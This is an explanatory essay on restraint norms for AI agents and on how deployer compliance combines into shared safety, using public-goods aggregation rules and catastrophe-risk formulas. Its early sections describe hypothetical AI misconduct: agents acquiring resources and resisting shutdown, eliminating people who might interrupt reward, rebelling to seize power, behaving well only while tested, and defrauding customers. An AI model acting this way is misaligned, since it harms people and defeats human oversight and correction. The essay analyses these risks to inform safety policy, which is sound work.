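# Weakest-link risk and the need for universal compliance with AI agent restraint norms

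## What do restraint norms for AI agents ask, and of whom?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can split a single request into subtasks and then send emails, run programs or spend money until it has finished. A restraint norm is a rule, voluntary or legal, that the people who run such agents should give them only limited goals. The worry behind it is that a capable agent with an open-ended goal could do irreversible harm. Some people will break any such rule, and how much protection remains depends on how many others follow it and how everyone's choices combine.

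Researchers define "agent" slightly differently. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use it for software that can make plans to fit its context in settings where outcomes are uncertain. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a test they could apply to real products. They counted a system as an agent if it works with minimal oversight, pursues high-level objectives such as "make money", can change things in its environment and copes with vague instructions across related tasks. In practice, this required, among other things, at least three tool calls without help.

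Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives an agent a web browser, a payment card and access to the shop's accounts. The owner is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets an agent's goal and runs it. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. If the owner types "earn as much as possible", the system is a maximizing agent, one told or trained to get as much of something as possible, with no amount that counts as enough. If the owner instead types "earn $5,000 by Friday within this budget, then stop", it is a limited-ambition agent, one whose goal has bounds on scope, time, resources or degree, so that the agent can finish it. Here the $5,000 bounds the degree, Friday the time and the budget the resources. The instruction doesn't bound the scope, meaning the kinds of business the agent may go into, so a careful owner would add that too.

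### Why a goal without an end is more dangerous

Every extra resource helps the agent with the open-ended instruction. More cash buys more stock, and a second bank account keeps the shop trading if the bank freezes the first. Stopping never helps, because if the owner switches the agent off on Saturday, it earns nothing on Sunday. AI researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence. As Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) summarises it, almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive, acquire resources and avoid modification.

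Michael K. Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a sharper version of this argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He discussed reinforcement learners, which developers train by giving them a numerical reward. A very advanced one will be good at maximizing reward, he argued, and truly maximizing reward requires eliminating anything that might interrupt it, including people. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do and that it could successfully take over. An agent that cannot get beyond the shop's accounts does not meet the second condition. Cohen presents his conclusion as a claim about one class of agents and does not predict whether anyone will build them.

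The Friday instruction removes much of this motive. Once the $5,000 is in the account, more money does not further the goal, and neither does avoiding a shutdown after Friday. But the instruction does not make the agent safe. The agent could raise the money by defrauding customers, which is quick and well within budget. It could also keep trying to make success more certain, because there is always another reserve to hold or another risk to remove. Cohen makes the same point about an agent that has already set its own reward to the maximum. Such an agent can always use more energy to lower the chance of an interruption a little, but the chance never reaches zero. Agents also sometimes fail to follow instructions, in which case the instruction does not limit them.

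The deadline is probably the bound in the example that best addresses the problem of endless certainty. Cohen has proposed a design, Boxed Myopic AI, that relies almost entirely on a deadline. A reinforcement learner works inside a sealed room and is built to maximize only the reward of the current episode. When a person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward. Such an agent could not deal with the wider economy at any speed, as Cohen concedes, so it would be nearly useless to a shop owner.

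Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes a looser arrangement that more firms could accept. AI systems propose plans, people choose among them, and specialised agents then carry out the pieces "on budget and within schedule". This organises work on roughly the same principle as the Friday instruction.

A deployer can follow much of the existing guidance without limiting an agent's goal. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles, including least privilege (an agent gets no more access than its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. Least privilege comes closest to restraint as meant here, because it can include limits on resources, such as a spending limit on an agent's payment card. But none of the ten principles' titles concerns how much the agent should try to achieve.

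### Three proposals for restraint

Forethought, a research organisation, wants the companies that build the most advanced models to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, though its proposal would forbid nothing. Each additional dollar would matter less to such an AI than the one before, and it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant as insurance in case an AI turns out to have goals that its developers never intended. People could then pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a modest but likely payment to a gamble on seizing power.

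A worked example from Forethought shows how small the wages could be. It gives the AI the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars, so utility never exceeds 1. Suppose the AI sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed and bring it almost unlimited wealth, and a 51% chance that people would honour a promise to pay it x dollars. If the rebellion fails or the promise is broken, it gets nothing. Rebelling is then worth about 0.50, and cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperating is worth more once x exceeds 100 × ln 51, so a promise of $394 is enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would need to be offered more than half the resources of the universe, even if it fully trusted the offer.

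Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse AI would still rebel if it were nearly certain of success, and that one with far too much risk aversion would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over working for a 51% chance of $394. Training is also limited to small gambles, since nobody can rehearse a real opportunity to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether risk aversion carries over to new situations, and Forethought describes the experiments as showing substantial but imperfect transfer from low stakes to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging evidence about how models choose between gambles, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they could take real power.

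A risk-averse AI is also not quite a limited-ambition agent. It still prefers more money to less, although by the formula above the first $394 gives it 98% of the maximum possible utility. Forethought accepts that AIs with no interest in resources would plausibly be better, but doubts that developers could produce them, because so many training tasks reward gathering resources. The proposal also doesn't restrain the deployer's business. The shop owner could still type "earn as much as possible" and expect the agent to try, because the AI is risk-averse about its own wealth, and Forethought suggests pay schemes, like those for hedge fund traders, that would make it take bolder risks with its employer's money.

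In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", a line quoted in a statement from Cohen's institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, 2024). An LTPA, or long-term planning agent, is an algorithm that produces plans and ranks them by how well each would serve a given goal over a long time horizon. They also want governments to put strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents and to require developers to report.

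Their argument depends on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, a tester must offer it either a real opportunity, which is reckless, or a fake one, which a capable agent may recognize. An agent that recognizes the test has an incentive to behave well until it is over. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators would need proxies for capability, such as the amount of computation used in training, and he gave only rough orders of magnitude for the limit. He accepted that the ban would cover some harmless systems. Systems that purely imitate people could be exempt, and the rules would loosen once there was a way to verify that an advanced planning agent was safe.

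This ban would not affect most shop owners. A weak agent with the open-ended instruction would stay legal because it could not escape anyone's control. A very capable long-range planning agent would be illegal to build, even if its only task were to earn $5 million by 2035 and then stop.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses a path through the program; at the third, which tool to call; and at the fourth, whether to continue and with which step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They point out that up to the fourth level, developers decide which code an agent can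 reach, so they can, for example, block messages to outsiders. At the fifth, developers lose that control. Mitchell and colleagues would keep semi-autonomous systems, with clear labels for each level, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and new methods for checking that it stays within its limits.

Their evidence is a review of earlier research and product marketing, which identifies risks that plausibly grow with autonomy but does not measure how fast they grow. The proposal's reach also depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 products includes Claude Code, a coding agent that can do general-purpose tasks through code. The proposal would rule out well-known products if running new code is enough to put a system on the top level, but far fewer if a sealed-off test environment counts as a predefined constraint. On either reading, the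 size of the goal is irrelevant. A fully autonomous agent would be prohibited even for the $5,000 job, while an agent with a fixed set of tools could still earn as much as possible.

So a deployer could follow all of these proposals and still set an open-ended goal. They are examples of restraint in a broad sense, and each puts the main duty on developers. A restraint norm in the strict sense binds deployers, because they choose the goal.

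### Developers, deployers and runs

A defector is a deployer who does not follow the restraint norm, whether by choice, carelessness or ignorance. Drexler warns that the people who deploy AI "might be incompetent, irresponsible, or malicious". The shop owner could defect by wanting more than $5,000, by forgetting the words "then stop", or by buying a ready-made agent without knowing that its hidden settings contain an open-ended goal.

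If compliance is up to developers, very few parties have to agree. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three companies could build a form of restraint into almost the whole list. But the list covers only widely used, general-purpose products open to the public, and leaves out tools that companies build for internal use. Another directory that Staufer and colleagues mention has more than 600 entries.

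Deployers are far more numerous. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents, or over 1,200, said that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Individuals who deploy agents add to that number. Deployers also decide much of what an agent is free to do. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* rates autonomy from level 1, where the user operates the system, to level 5, where the user only observes. Business agents are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. Often a company other than the model's developer or the deployer builds the agent, and no single party in this chain is clearly responsible for the result.

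Individual runs, each a single launch of an agent on a single goal, are the most numerous of all. There is a case for applying the rule to them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that an agent's dangerous abilities come mainly from computation while it is running, so the scale of computation, the usual measure in existing rules, is a poor guide to the risk. A regulator who accepts this has to look at how agents operate as well as how developers made them.

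How many must comply depends on whether one counts runs, deployers or developers. Suppose a thousand deployers each start a hundred runs a day. If 999 of them always set limits and one never does, a hundred unrestrained runs start every day, and compliance among runs is 99.9%. The result is the same on average if all thousand intend to comply but one run in a thousand, at random, goes out without its stopping point because somebody left out a line. Each deployer starts 3,000 runs in a 30-day month, though, so a regulator who counts deployers with no slips that month would report 99.9% compliance in the first case and about 5% in the second. If three developers supply these deployers in equal shares and one drops its built-in restraints, compliance among developers falls to 67% and a third of all runs lose a layer of protection.

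Runs of the same model may not be separate risks. Forethought faces this problem in deciding which copies of an AI to pay for cooperating. If each copy values money that goes to other copies as much as its own, paying one copy about 10 cents a day would keep all of them cooperating. If copies value only their own pay, each one needs the 10 cents. Forethought recommends paying each copy, to be safe in both cases. The same uncertainty affects how to count compliance, because a hundred thousand runs could be a hundred thousand small risks or something closer to one large risk.

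Whatever unit the norms apply to, somebody will fail to comply. How much that matters depends on how the harms combine. If the least restrained agent sets the outcome for everyone, the one shop owner who types "earn as much as possible" can undo the care of the other 999. If harms add up, that owner contributes one share among many.

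## How do separate efforts combine into shared safety?

Safety from dangerous AI agents is a public good. Public goods are nonrival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and usually nonexcludable, meaning nobody can shut others out of the benefit. Whiteside (2009), reviewing the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light warns every ship. If 999 deployers keep their agents from disrupting the banking system, the thousandth deployer's bank stays open too, whatever that deployer has done.

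The thousandth deployer is therefore tempted to free-ride, benefiting from shared safety while leaving others to provide it. In the Oxford-led paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit.

The damage a free-rider does depends on the aggregation rule, the function that turns individual contributions into the amount everyone shares. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up. In 1983, the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this rule with two others.

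### Sum, minimum and maximum

Let x₁ to xₙ stand for the efforts of n participants and X for the amount of the good they all get. The three rules are:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, retell Hirshleifer's example of the minimum, a circular island ringed by a dyke. Each islander builds one stretch, and the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is because the sea comes in there. For the maximum, Arce and Sandler use research, where the greatest effort achieves a breakthrough that benefits everyone. Summation fits a city wall whose strength depends on its builders' total work.

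Suppose an inspector scores five deployers' safeguards from 0 to 10, and the scores are 9, 9, 8, 9 and 2. The table shows the shared level of safety under each rule, and what happens to that level if one deployer improves by one point.

| Change | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 2 | 9 |
| The 2 becomes a 3 | 38 | 3 | 9 |
| The 8 becomes a 9 | 38 | 2 | 9 |
| One 9 becomes a 10 | 38 | 2 | 10 |

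The columns use different scales, so only changes within a column are meaningful. Under summation, a one-point improvement adds the same amount to shared safety whichever deployer makes it. Under weakest-link, only the worst deployer's improvement counts, and under best-shot, only an improvement that raises the top score does.

The rules differ just as much in how far one lapse lowers safety. If the fifth deployer had started at 8 and then slipped to 2, the sum would have fallen from 43 to 37, a loss of 14%. The minimum would have fallen from 8 to 2, a loss of 75%, and the maximum would have stayed the same. Under the weakest-link rule, the other four could then also slip to 2 without reducing safety further, so most of their effort would add no safety.

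A weakest-link good also becomes harder to improve as its minimum rises, because more deployers have to contribute. Raising the minimum from 2 to 8 takes work from one deployer, raising it from 8 to 9 takes work from two, and reaching 10 takes work from all five.

### Who does the work, and who free-rides?

The table uses fixed scores. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian asks what scores people would choose. He studies the reliability and security of computer systems that several people maintain. Each participant i values a working system at vᵢ and pays cᵢ per unit of effort, and the system works with probability P(X). Each participant chooses the effort xᵢ that maximizes P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. Varian looks for Nash equilibria, in which no participant could do better by changing only their own effort.

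Suppose a bank and a small shop rely on the same payment system. A working system is worth 100 to the bank and 5 to the shop, and a unit of effort costs either of them 1. Let P(X) = 1 − e^(−X) be the probability that the system works given effort X, so that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Acting alone, the bank would stop at ln 100, or about 4.6 units, because any further effort would cost more than it was worth. The shop would stop at ln 5, or about 1.6 units.

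Under summation, the bank puts in 4.6 units and the shop puts in none, because the bank already provides more reliability than the shop would pay for. The system works 99% of the time. Best-shot gives the same result. Varian finds that, in general, under both rules the participant with the most to gain per unit of cost supplies all the effort and everyone else free-rides.

In the weakest-link case, the bank cannot make the system more reliable by exceeding the shop's 1.6 units of effort, so it matches the shop, and the system works at most 80% of the time. The participant with the least to gain per unit of cost determines the outcome for everyone. The bank gets far less reliability than it would be willing to pay for, even though nobody free-rides in the ordinary sense.

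If the two chose the effort that maximized their combined benefit, each would put in about 4.0 units and the system would work 98% of the time. The shop would lose, because it would put in 2.4 more units of effort for extra reliability worth only 0.9 to it. The bank would gain nearly 16, so it could compensate the shop many times over. Without compensation or a rule requiring more effort, the shop has no reason to go beyond 1.6 units.

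Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, corrected his earlier diagram of this two-person case. The original showed each person's indifference curves, the lines that join equally good outcomes, bending where they should be straight. They should be straight where the other person contributes more, because only your own contribution then affects your payoff. The correction did not change the conclusion that the equilibrium is at the lower of the two preferred levels (1.6 in the example), the efficient point is higher, and beyond the equilibrium one person can gain only at the other's expense.

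The gap between 80% and 98% comes entirely from the difference between the bank and the shop. If all participants have the same values and costs, Varian finds no gap under weakest-link, however many participants there are. Each pays for their own link and gets back the full benefit of raising it, as long as the others keep pace. Under summation, identical participants do too little, and the shortfall grows with their number because total effort stays the same while more people benefit from it. This is why we should expect less free-riding under weakest-link than under the other rules. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested that expectation in the laboratory.

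The thousand deployers in the earlier example probably differ in how hard they find it to take care. When Varian lets this difficulty vary and draws more participants at random, systems become more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest-link. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort easy, which helps when one person can do the work for all. It is also more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard, and under weakest-link that person limits the safety of the whole group. Adding deployers therefore makes a system that depends on a weakest-link restraint norm less reliable, even if the average deployer stays as careful as before.

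Even the 80% is optimistic. If the shop expects the bank to put in only half a unit, the shop's best choice is also half a unit, and the same is true for the bank. Every matching pair of efforts from 0 to 1.6 is an equilibrium. Hirshleifer thought people would settle on the highest, since both prefer it. Varian agrees that this is the natural outcome, and adds that if the bank visibly moves first, it has no reason to stop short of 1.6, because it knows the shop will match it. Under summation, moving first can do harm, since the first mover may contribute nothing and leave the others to fill the gap. But Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, point out that experiments have not supported the idea that people settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone. A group of deployers who expect one another to be careless may stay careless, even if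 all of them would prefer to be careful together.

Varian also works out which penalties would get people to make the right amount of effort. Under summation, it is enough to fine whoever can prevent failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. Under weakest-link, fining one party generally fails because both have to act. Varian therefore turns to a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of due care and anyone who falls below it pays the other's losses if the system fails. With the standard at 4.0 units, a shop that did less would risk paying the bank's loss of 100 on top of its own 5, so it would rather meet the standard. A known standard also lets everyone predict which of the many equilibria will occur. A restraint norm with legal force would work much the same way, provided that a court could tell who had fallen short and that the shop could pay.

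### Weaker links and better shots

Arce and Sandler think few of the world's shared problems depend strictly on the smallest or the largest contribution. Even on the island, a high stretch of dyke may do some good if the ground behind it slopes the right way. They therefore use two less strict categories. For a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the greatest marginal effect, followed by the second smallest, and so on up. Examples are pest control and protection against computer viruses, where each user's precautions help others on the network somewhat, but the least careful user's precautions help most. For a better-shot good, the largest contribution has the greatest marginal effect, followed by the second largest. They cite the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, where even the second-best effort brought benefits.

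Hirshleifer's correction contains a formula for the cases between minimum and sum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, gives each rank a weight, and adds up the weighted amounts. If all the weights are 1, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it is weakest-link. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, another point from the lowest-scoring deployer, at 2, adds a full point to shared safety. Another point from the second lowest, at 8, adds half a point, and another from the highest adds about 0.06.

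Cornes and Hartley cover the whole range with a single formula, which economists call the constant-elasticity form:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's are fixed weights, and ρ determines how well one person's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1, the formula gives the weighted sum of the efforts. As ρ falls below 1, low contributions matter more, until only the lowest counts in the limit of minus infinity. As ρ rises above 1, high contributions matter more, until only the highest counts in the limit of plus infinity. The next table applies the formula to the five deployers with every β set to 1/5, so ρ = 1 gives their average effort.

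| ρ | Shared safety at 9, 9, 8, 9, 2 | If the 2 becomes a 3 | If one 9 becomes a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.76 | 4.12 | 2.76 |
| −1 | 5.22 | 6.32 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 7.40 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| 5 | 8.41 | 8.41 | 8.71 |

At ρ = −1, a one-point improvement by the worst deployer adds about 18 times as much to shared safety as the same improvement by one of the best. At ρ = −5, improvement by the best deployers adds almost nothing, and for most purposes one could treat shared safety as a weakest-link good.

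If ρ is negative, a single deployer who contributes nothing brings the shared level to zero, however careful the others are. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the other participants' contributions still count, so at ρ = 0.5, scores of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 0 give a shared level of about 5.6. One total defector can therefore reduce shared safety to zero even under rules well short of the strict minimum, but not under every rule that favours the weakest. Anyone who describes AI safety as a weaker-link good needs to specify roughly where ρ lies before drawing conclusions about universal compliance.

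Cornes and Hartley prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences, there is exactly one equilibrium when ρ is below 1. They also show that as ρ falls towards the weakest-link limit, which has many equilibria, this equilibrium typically does not approach the one Hirshleifer favoured. When ρ is above 1, there are usually several equilibria, which differ in who does the work.

A softer rule can also bring free-riding back. In Arce and Sandler's example, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version of their weaker-link game, seven of the nine possible combinations are equilibria, including the best one, where both countries contribute 2. In another version, where the benefit of each further unit falls more steeply, the only equilibria without randomizing have one country contributing a single unit and the other nothing. The contributor gets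 a net benefit of 1 and the free-rider gets 3, although each would get 4 if both contributed 2. So even a country that knows low contributions do the most damage may not match the other's effort.

### When the effort consists of not doing something

People have to build dykes and make vaccines, but deployers follow a restraint norm by not producing a public bad. A public bad is the harmful counterpart of a public good and affects everyone. Pollution is the usual example.

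The same rules apply to public bads, but minimum and maximum change places. Let hᵢ be the harm that deployer i's agents could do, and let the safeguard score be xᵢ = 10 − hᵢ. The five deployers then have harm scores of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 8. If the most dangerous deployer determines the harm that everyone suffers, that harm is 8, and shared safety is 10 − 8 = 2, the same as the lowest safeguard score. In general:

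min(10 − h₁, …, 10 − hₙ) = 10 − max(h₁, …, hₙ)

"Safety depends on the least careful deployer" and "harm depends on the most dangerous deployer" are therefore the same claim. Likewise, harms that add up correspond to safeguards that add up. The harm scores total 13, and 50 − 13 = 37. Weakest-link safety corresponds to best-shot harm, but someone who reads about a "best-shot" catastrophe may wrongly conclude that one good actor could prevent it.

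Best-shot safety makes little sense for restraint, because the most restrained deployer doesn't determine how much harm everyone suffers. A shop owner who adds "then stop" to an instruction may make their own agent harmless, but this doesn't change anyone else's agent. Best-shot safety needs an active contribution, such as a cure, a warning system or a better method of control.

These formulas treat the amount of harm as certain. But a deployer's agents may cause a catastrophe only with some probability. A second or third defector then also adds to the danger, so the weakest-link rule must be restated in terms of probabilities.

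### Barrett's classes, and where AI safety fits

Barrett sorts global public goods into five classes, one of which is restraint (table reproduced in AI Impacts, 2016). A "single best effort" good, such as asteroid defence, depends on the best effort by one country or coalition. A "weakest link" good, such as eradicating a disease, depends on the weakest effort. An "aggregate effort" good, such as limiting climate change, depends on the total effort. "Mutual restraint" depends on countries not doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. "Coordination" depends on countries doing the same thing, such as using one standard for measuring time.

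The first three correspond to best-shot, weakest-link and summation. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), another review of Barrett's book, places them on a spectrum by how many countries must cooperate. Monaco could emit as much greenhouse gas as it liked without much effect on the climate, whereas polio survives if one country fails to eliminate it. A restraint norm could resemble either case, depending on whether one deployer's defection has little effect, like Monaco's emissions, or defeats the whole effort, like one country's failure to eliminate polio.

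Barrett treats mutual restraint as a separate category because it calls for different institutions. Eradicating a disease costs money, and rich countries may have to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Refraining from something has no such cost, so his table lists no need for financing or cost-sharing. Countries instead have to agree on what not to do and enforce the agreement through treaties, norms and customary law, which is difficult because each country may gain by breaking it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains why enforcement is harder between countries than within one. A state can order its industries to cut pollution, usually without compensating them, but there is no world government to give states such orders, so an international arrangement has to be self-enforcing.

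Restraint costs deployers money even when nobody bills them for it. A deployer who stops at $5,000 gives up whatever the agent would have earned next, and those with the most to give up may want something in return.

Barrett's fourth class, "mutual restraint", describes the kind of action required but not how the actions combine. One use of a nuclear weapon could end the taboo on using them, so that case is close to weakest-link. Open-air nuclear tests are closer to summation because each one adds some fallout. Placing a restraint norm for AI agents in this class therefore gives some guidance on how to organize and enforce it, but leaves open how many deployers must comply.

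AI Impacts made an early attempt to apply the scheme to AI, for a future in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. Controlling such a system would be a technical problem that calls for a single best effort, since one country's solution could serve everyone. Mutual restraint would mean that countries refrain from seizing the system's benefits for themselves. Using the nuclear taboo as a model, AI Impacts argued that a similar taboo might form if all the states able to build such a system understood the danger equally well. Those states are far fewer than the deployers of today's agents, and they could monitor one another far more easily.

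Blomquist and colleagues divide AI safety differently. Their "aggregate efforts" category includes the joint development of standards for safety assessment, which would need broad participation, partly to stop developers from moving to places with lighter rules. Their "weakest link" category includes basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for all. They compare this to disease surveillance. Their "single best-shot" category covers breakthroughs that others could adopt, such as advances in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system has certain properties.

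The assignments are plausible, but Blomquist and colleagues say only that they "could" or "might" fit, and they do not measure which rule any particular harm follows. Their categories also concern remedies more than harms. A country with poor monitoring is a weak link if a single AI system deployed there could do serious damage everywhere. If such systems mostly cause local losses, or small losses spread over many people, the country is one contributor among many, and getting it to comply reduces the total harm by its share.

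## How much does risk fall when only some deployers comply?

A deployer who ignores a restraint norm may well cause no harm. The shop's agent, for example, might trade through Saturday and simply make more money than its owner expected. But there is also some probability, q, that one defector's agents cause a catastrophe in a given period, such as a year.

The size of q depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines it as an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or is about as bad morally. A lower threshold would give a larger q. The paper also points out that AI poses several independent risks, any of which could lead to catastrophe, and that together they make one more likely. So q has to include every way a defector's agents could cause a catastrophe, from escaping their owner's control to serving an owner who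 means harm.

With N deployers and a compliance rate of c, there are N(1 − c) defectors. One defector causes no catastrophe with probability 1 − q. If the defectors' chances are independent, like separate rolls of a die, two of them cause none with probability (1 − q)², three with probability (1 − q)³, and so on. The risk is whatever remains once all the defectors are in the sum:

risk = 1 − (1 − q)^(N(1 − c))

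Besides independence, the formula assumes that compliant deployers are perfectly safe, that all defectors are equally dangerous and that N stays the same. None of this is realistic, but the simple case makes it easier to see how each assumption affects the result.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the closest published precedent, models how long a civilization lasts once thousands or millions of individuals have the power to end it. If E individuals have this power and each has a probability P of using it in any year, the civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). E includes machine intelligences as well as people.

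### Why this is not quite the weakest-link rule

Engineers call such an arrangement a series system. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2*, units are in series when the failure of any one of them before the end of the mission makes the whole system fail. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities. Two parts that work 95% and 80% of the time make a system that works 76% of the time, which is worse than either part alone.

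Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule sets a group's safety equal to the lowest score among its members. Suppose each deployer's score is the probability that their agents cause no catastrophe in a year. A compliant deployer scores 1, and a defector whose agents have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe scores 0.99. The lowest score is then 0.99 whether there is one defector or 500. Taken literally, the rule puts the risk at 1% in both cases, and persuading 499 of the 500 defectors to comply would not reduce it. If the deployers' risks are independent, multiplying their scores gives a risk of 1% with one defector and 99.3% with 500. Varian's version of the rule uses probabilities but also ignores the number of defectors.

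Early reliability engineers made the same mistake. They assumed a chain was exactly as strong as its weakest link, which was too optimistic because the stronger links sometimes fail too. A US Department of Defense handbook traces what was probably the first reliability model to the German team that built the V-1 missile during the Second World War.

So each additional defector adds risk, and each deployer who stops defecting reduces it by an amount that depends heavily on q. The table covers a thousand deployers over one year, using illustrative values of q rather than estimates.

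| Compliance | Defectors | Risk if q = 1% | Risk if q = 0.1% | Risk if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If q is 1%, getting half of the deployers to comply barely reduces the risk, and even when 90% comply, a catastrophe is more likely than not. If q is 0.01%, getting half to comply cuts the risk nearly in half. In every column, a single defector's agents could cause the catastrophe. Arguing for universal compliance on the ground that "it only takes one" is therefore incomplete, because that is true both when half-compliance barely helps and when it removes about half the danger.

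### The expected number of catastrophes

The missing step is an estimate of Nq(1 − c). This is the number of defectors multiplied by the danger of each, or the average number of catastrophes they would cause in the period if one catastrophe did not stop the next from happening. When q is small, (1 − q)^(N(1 − c)) is very close to e^(−Nq(1 − c)), so the risk is roughly

1 − e^(−Nq(1 − c))

and depends on nothing except the expected number. This is why the same figures recur across the table. A hundred defectors at 1% and a thousand at 0.1% both give an expected number of one and a risk of 63%.

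When the expected number of catastrophes is well below one, the risk is almost equal to it. Halving the number of defectors then nearly halves the risk, and the restraint norm works much like a summation good, with every deployer contributing a similar share. When the expected number is well above one, catastrophe is close to certain and remains so until few defectors are left. Reducing the expected number from ten to five lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, while reducing it from one to a tenth lowers the risk by more than 50 points. The strict weakest-link case, in which a single defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, appears only as q approaches 1.

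The shape of the curve also affects how much reason each deployer has to comply. With q at 1% and 500 defectors, one more deployer complying lowers the risk by about 0.007 percentage points. When only ten defectors are left, one more compliant deployer lowers it by 0.9 points, well over a hundred times as much. The first to comply would accept the full burden of restraint for almost no extra safety, and could reasonably want assurance that hundreds of others will follow. With q at 0.01%, this problem disappears because each deployer who complies lowers the risk by about 0.01 points, whether first or last.

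### How many defectors are too many?

Turning the formula round gives the compliance needed to keep the risk at or below a chosen level r:

c ≥ 1 − ln(1 − r) / (N ln(1 − q))

A risk target of r allows at most ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − q) defectors. If r is 5% and q is 1%, this is 5.1, so at most five deployers can defect. That requires 75% compliance among 20 deployers, 99.5% among 1,000, and 99.9995% among a million. We can therefore infer very little about safety from a target of 95% compliance unless we also know how many deployers there are.

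Accepting more risk only modestly reduces the compliance required. Even if a 50% chance of catastrophe were acceptable, only 68 of the thousand deployers could defect at q = 1%, so 93.2% would still have to comply. Lowering q reduces the required compliance much more. At q = 0.01%, keeping the risk to 5% allows 512 defectors, so just under half of the thousand would have to comply. Defences that made each defector a tenth as dangerous would allow about ten times as many defectors.

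Regulators can't make the problem easier by having fewer, larger deployers. For 20 deployers, 75% compliance is enough only if each deployer is small. If the thousand merged into 20 firms, each running the agents of 50 former deployers, the q of each firm would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so a single defecting firm would put the risk far above a 5% target.

The same reasoning applies to single runs. As in the earlier example, one deployer who never sets limits can start as many unrestrained runs as a thousand deployers who occasionally forget to set them. If every unrestrained run is equally and independently dangerous, the two cases carry the same risk, even though compliance among deployers differs greatly.

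Compliant deployers also carry some risk, because some agents don't follow their instructions. If that risk is 0.01% each, a thousand compliant deployers carry a combined risk of 9.5%, so even full compliance would not meet a 5% target. If ten of the thousand defect and carry a 1% risk each, the combined risk is 18%, and about half of it comes from the deployers who comply.

### Unequal defectors

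The formula uses the same q for every defector. When q varies, the chance of no catastrophe is the product of (1 − q₁), (1 − q₂) and so on, and the expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the individual q's. For a given set of defectors, using their average q gives nearly the right risk. Ten defectors at 1% give a risk of 9.6%, while nine at 0.1% and one at 9.1%, which have the same average, give 9.9%.

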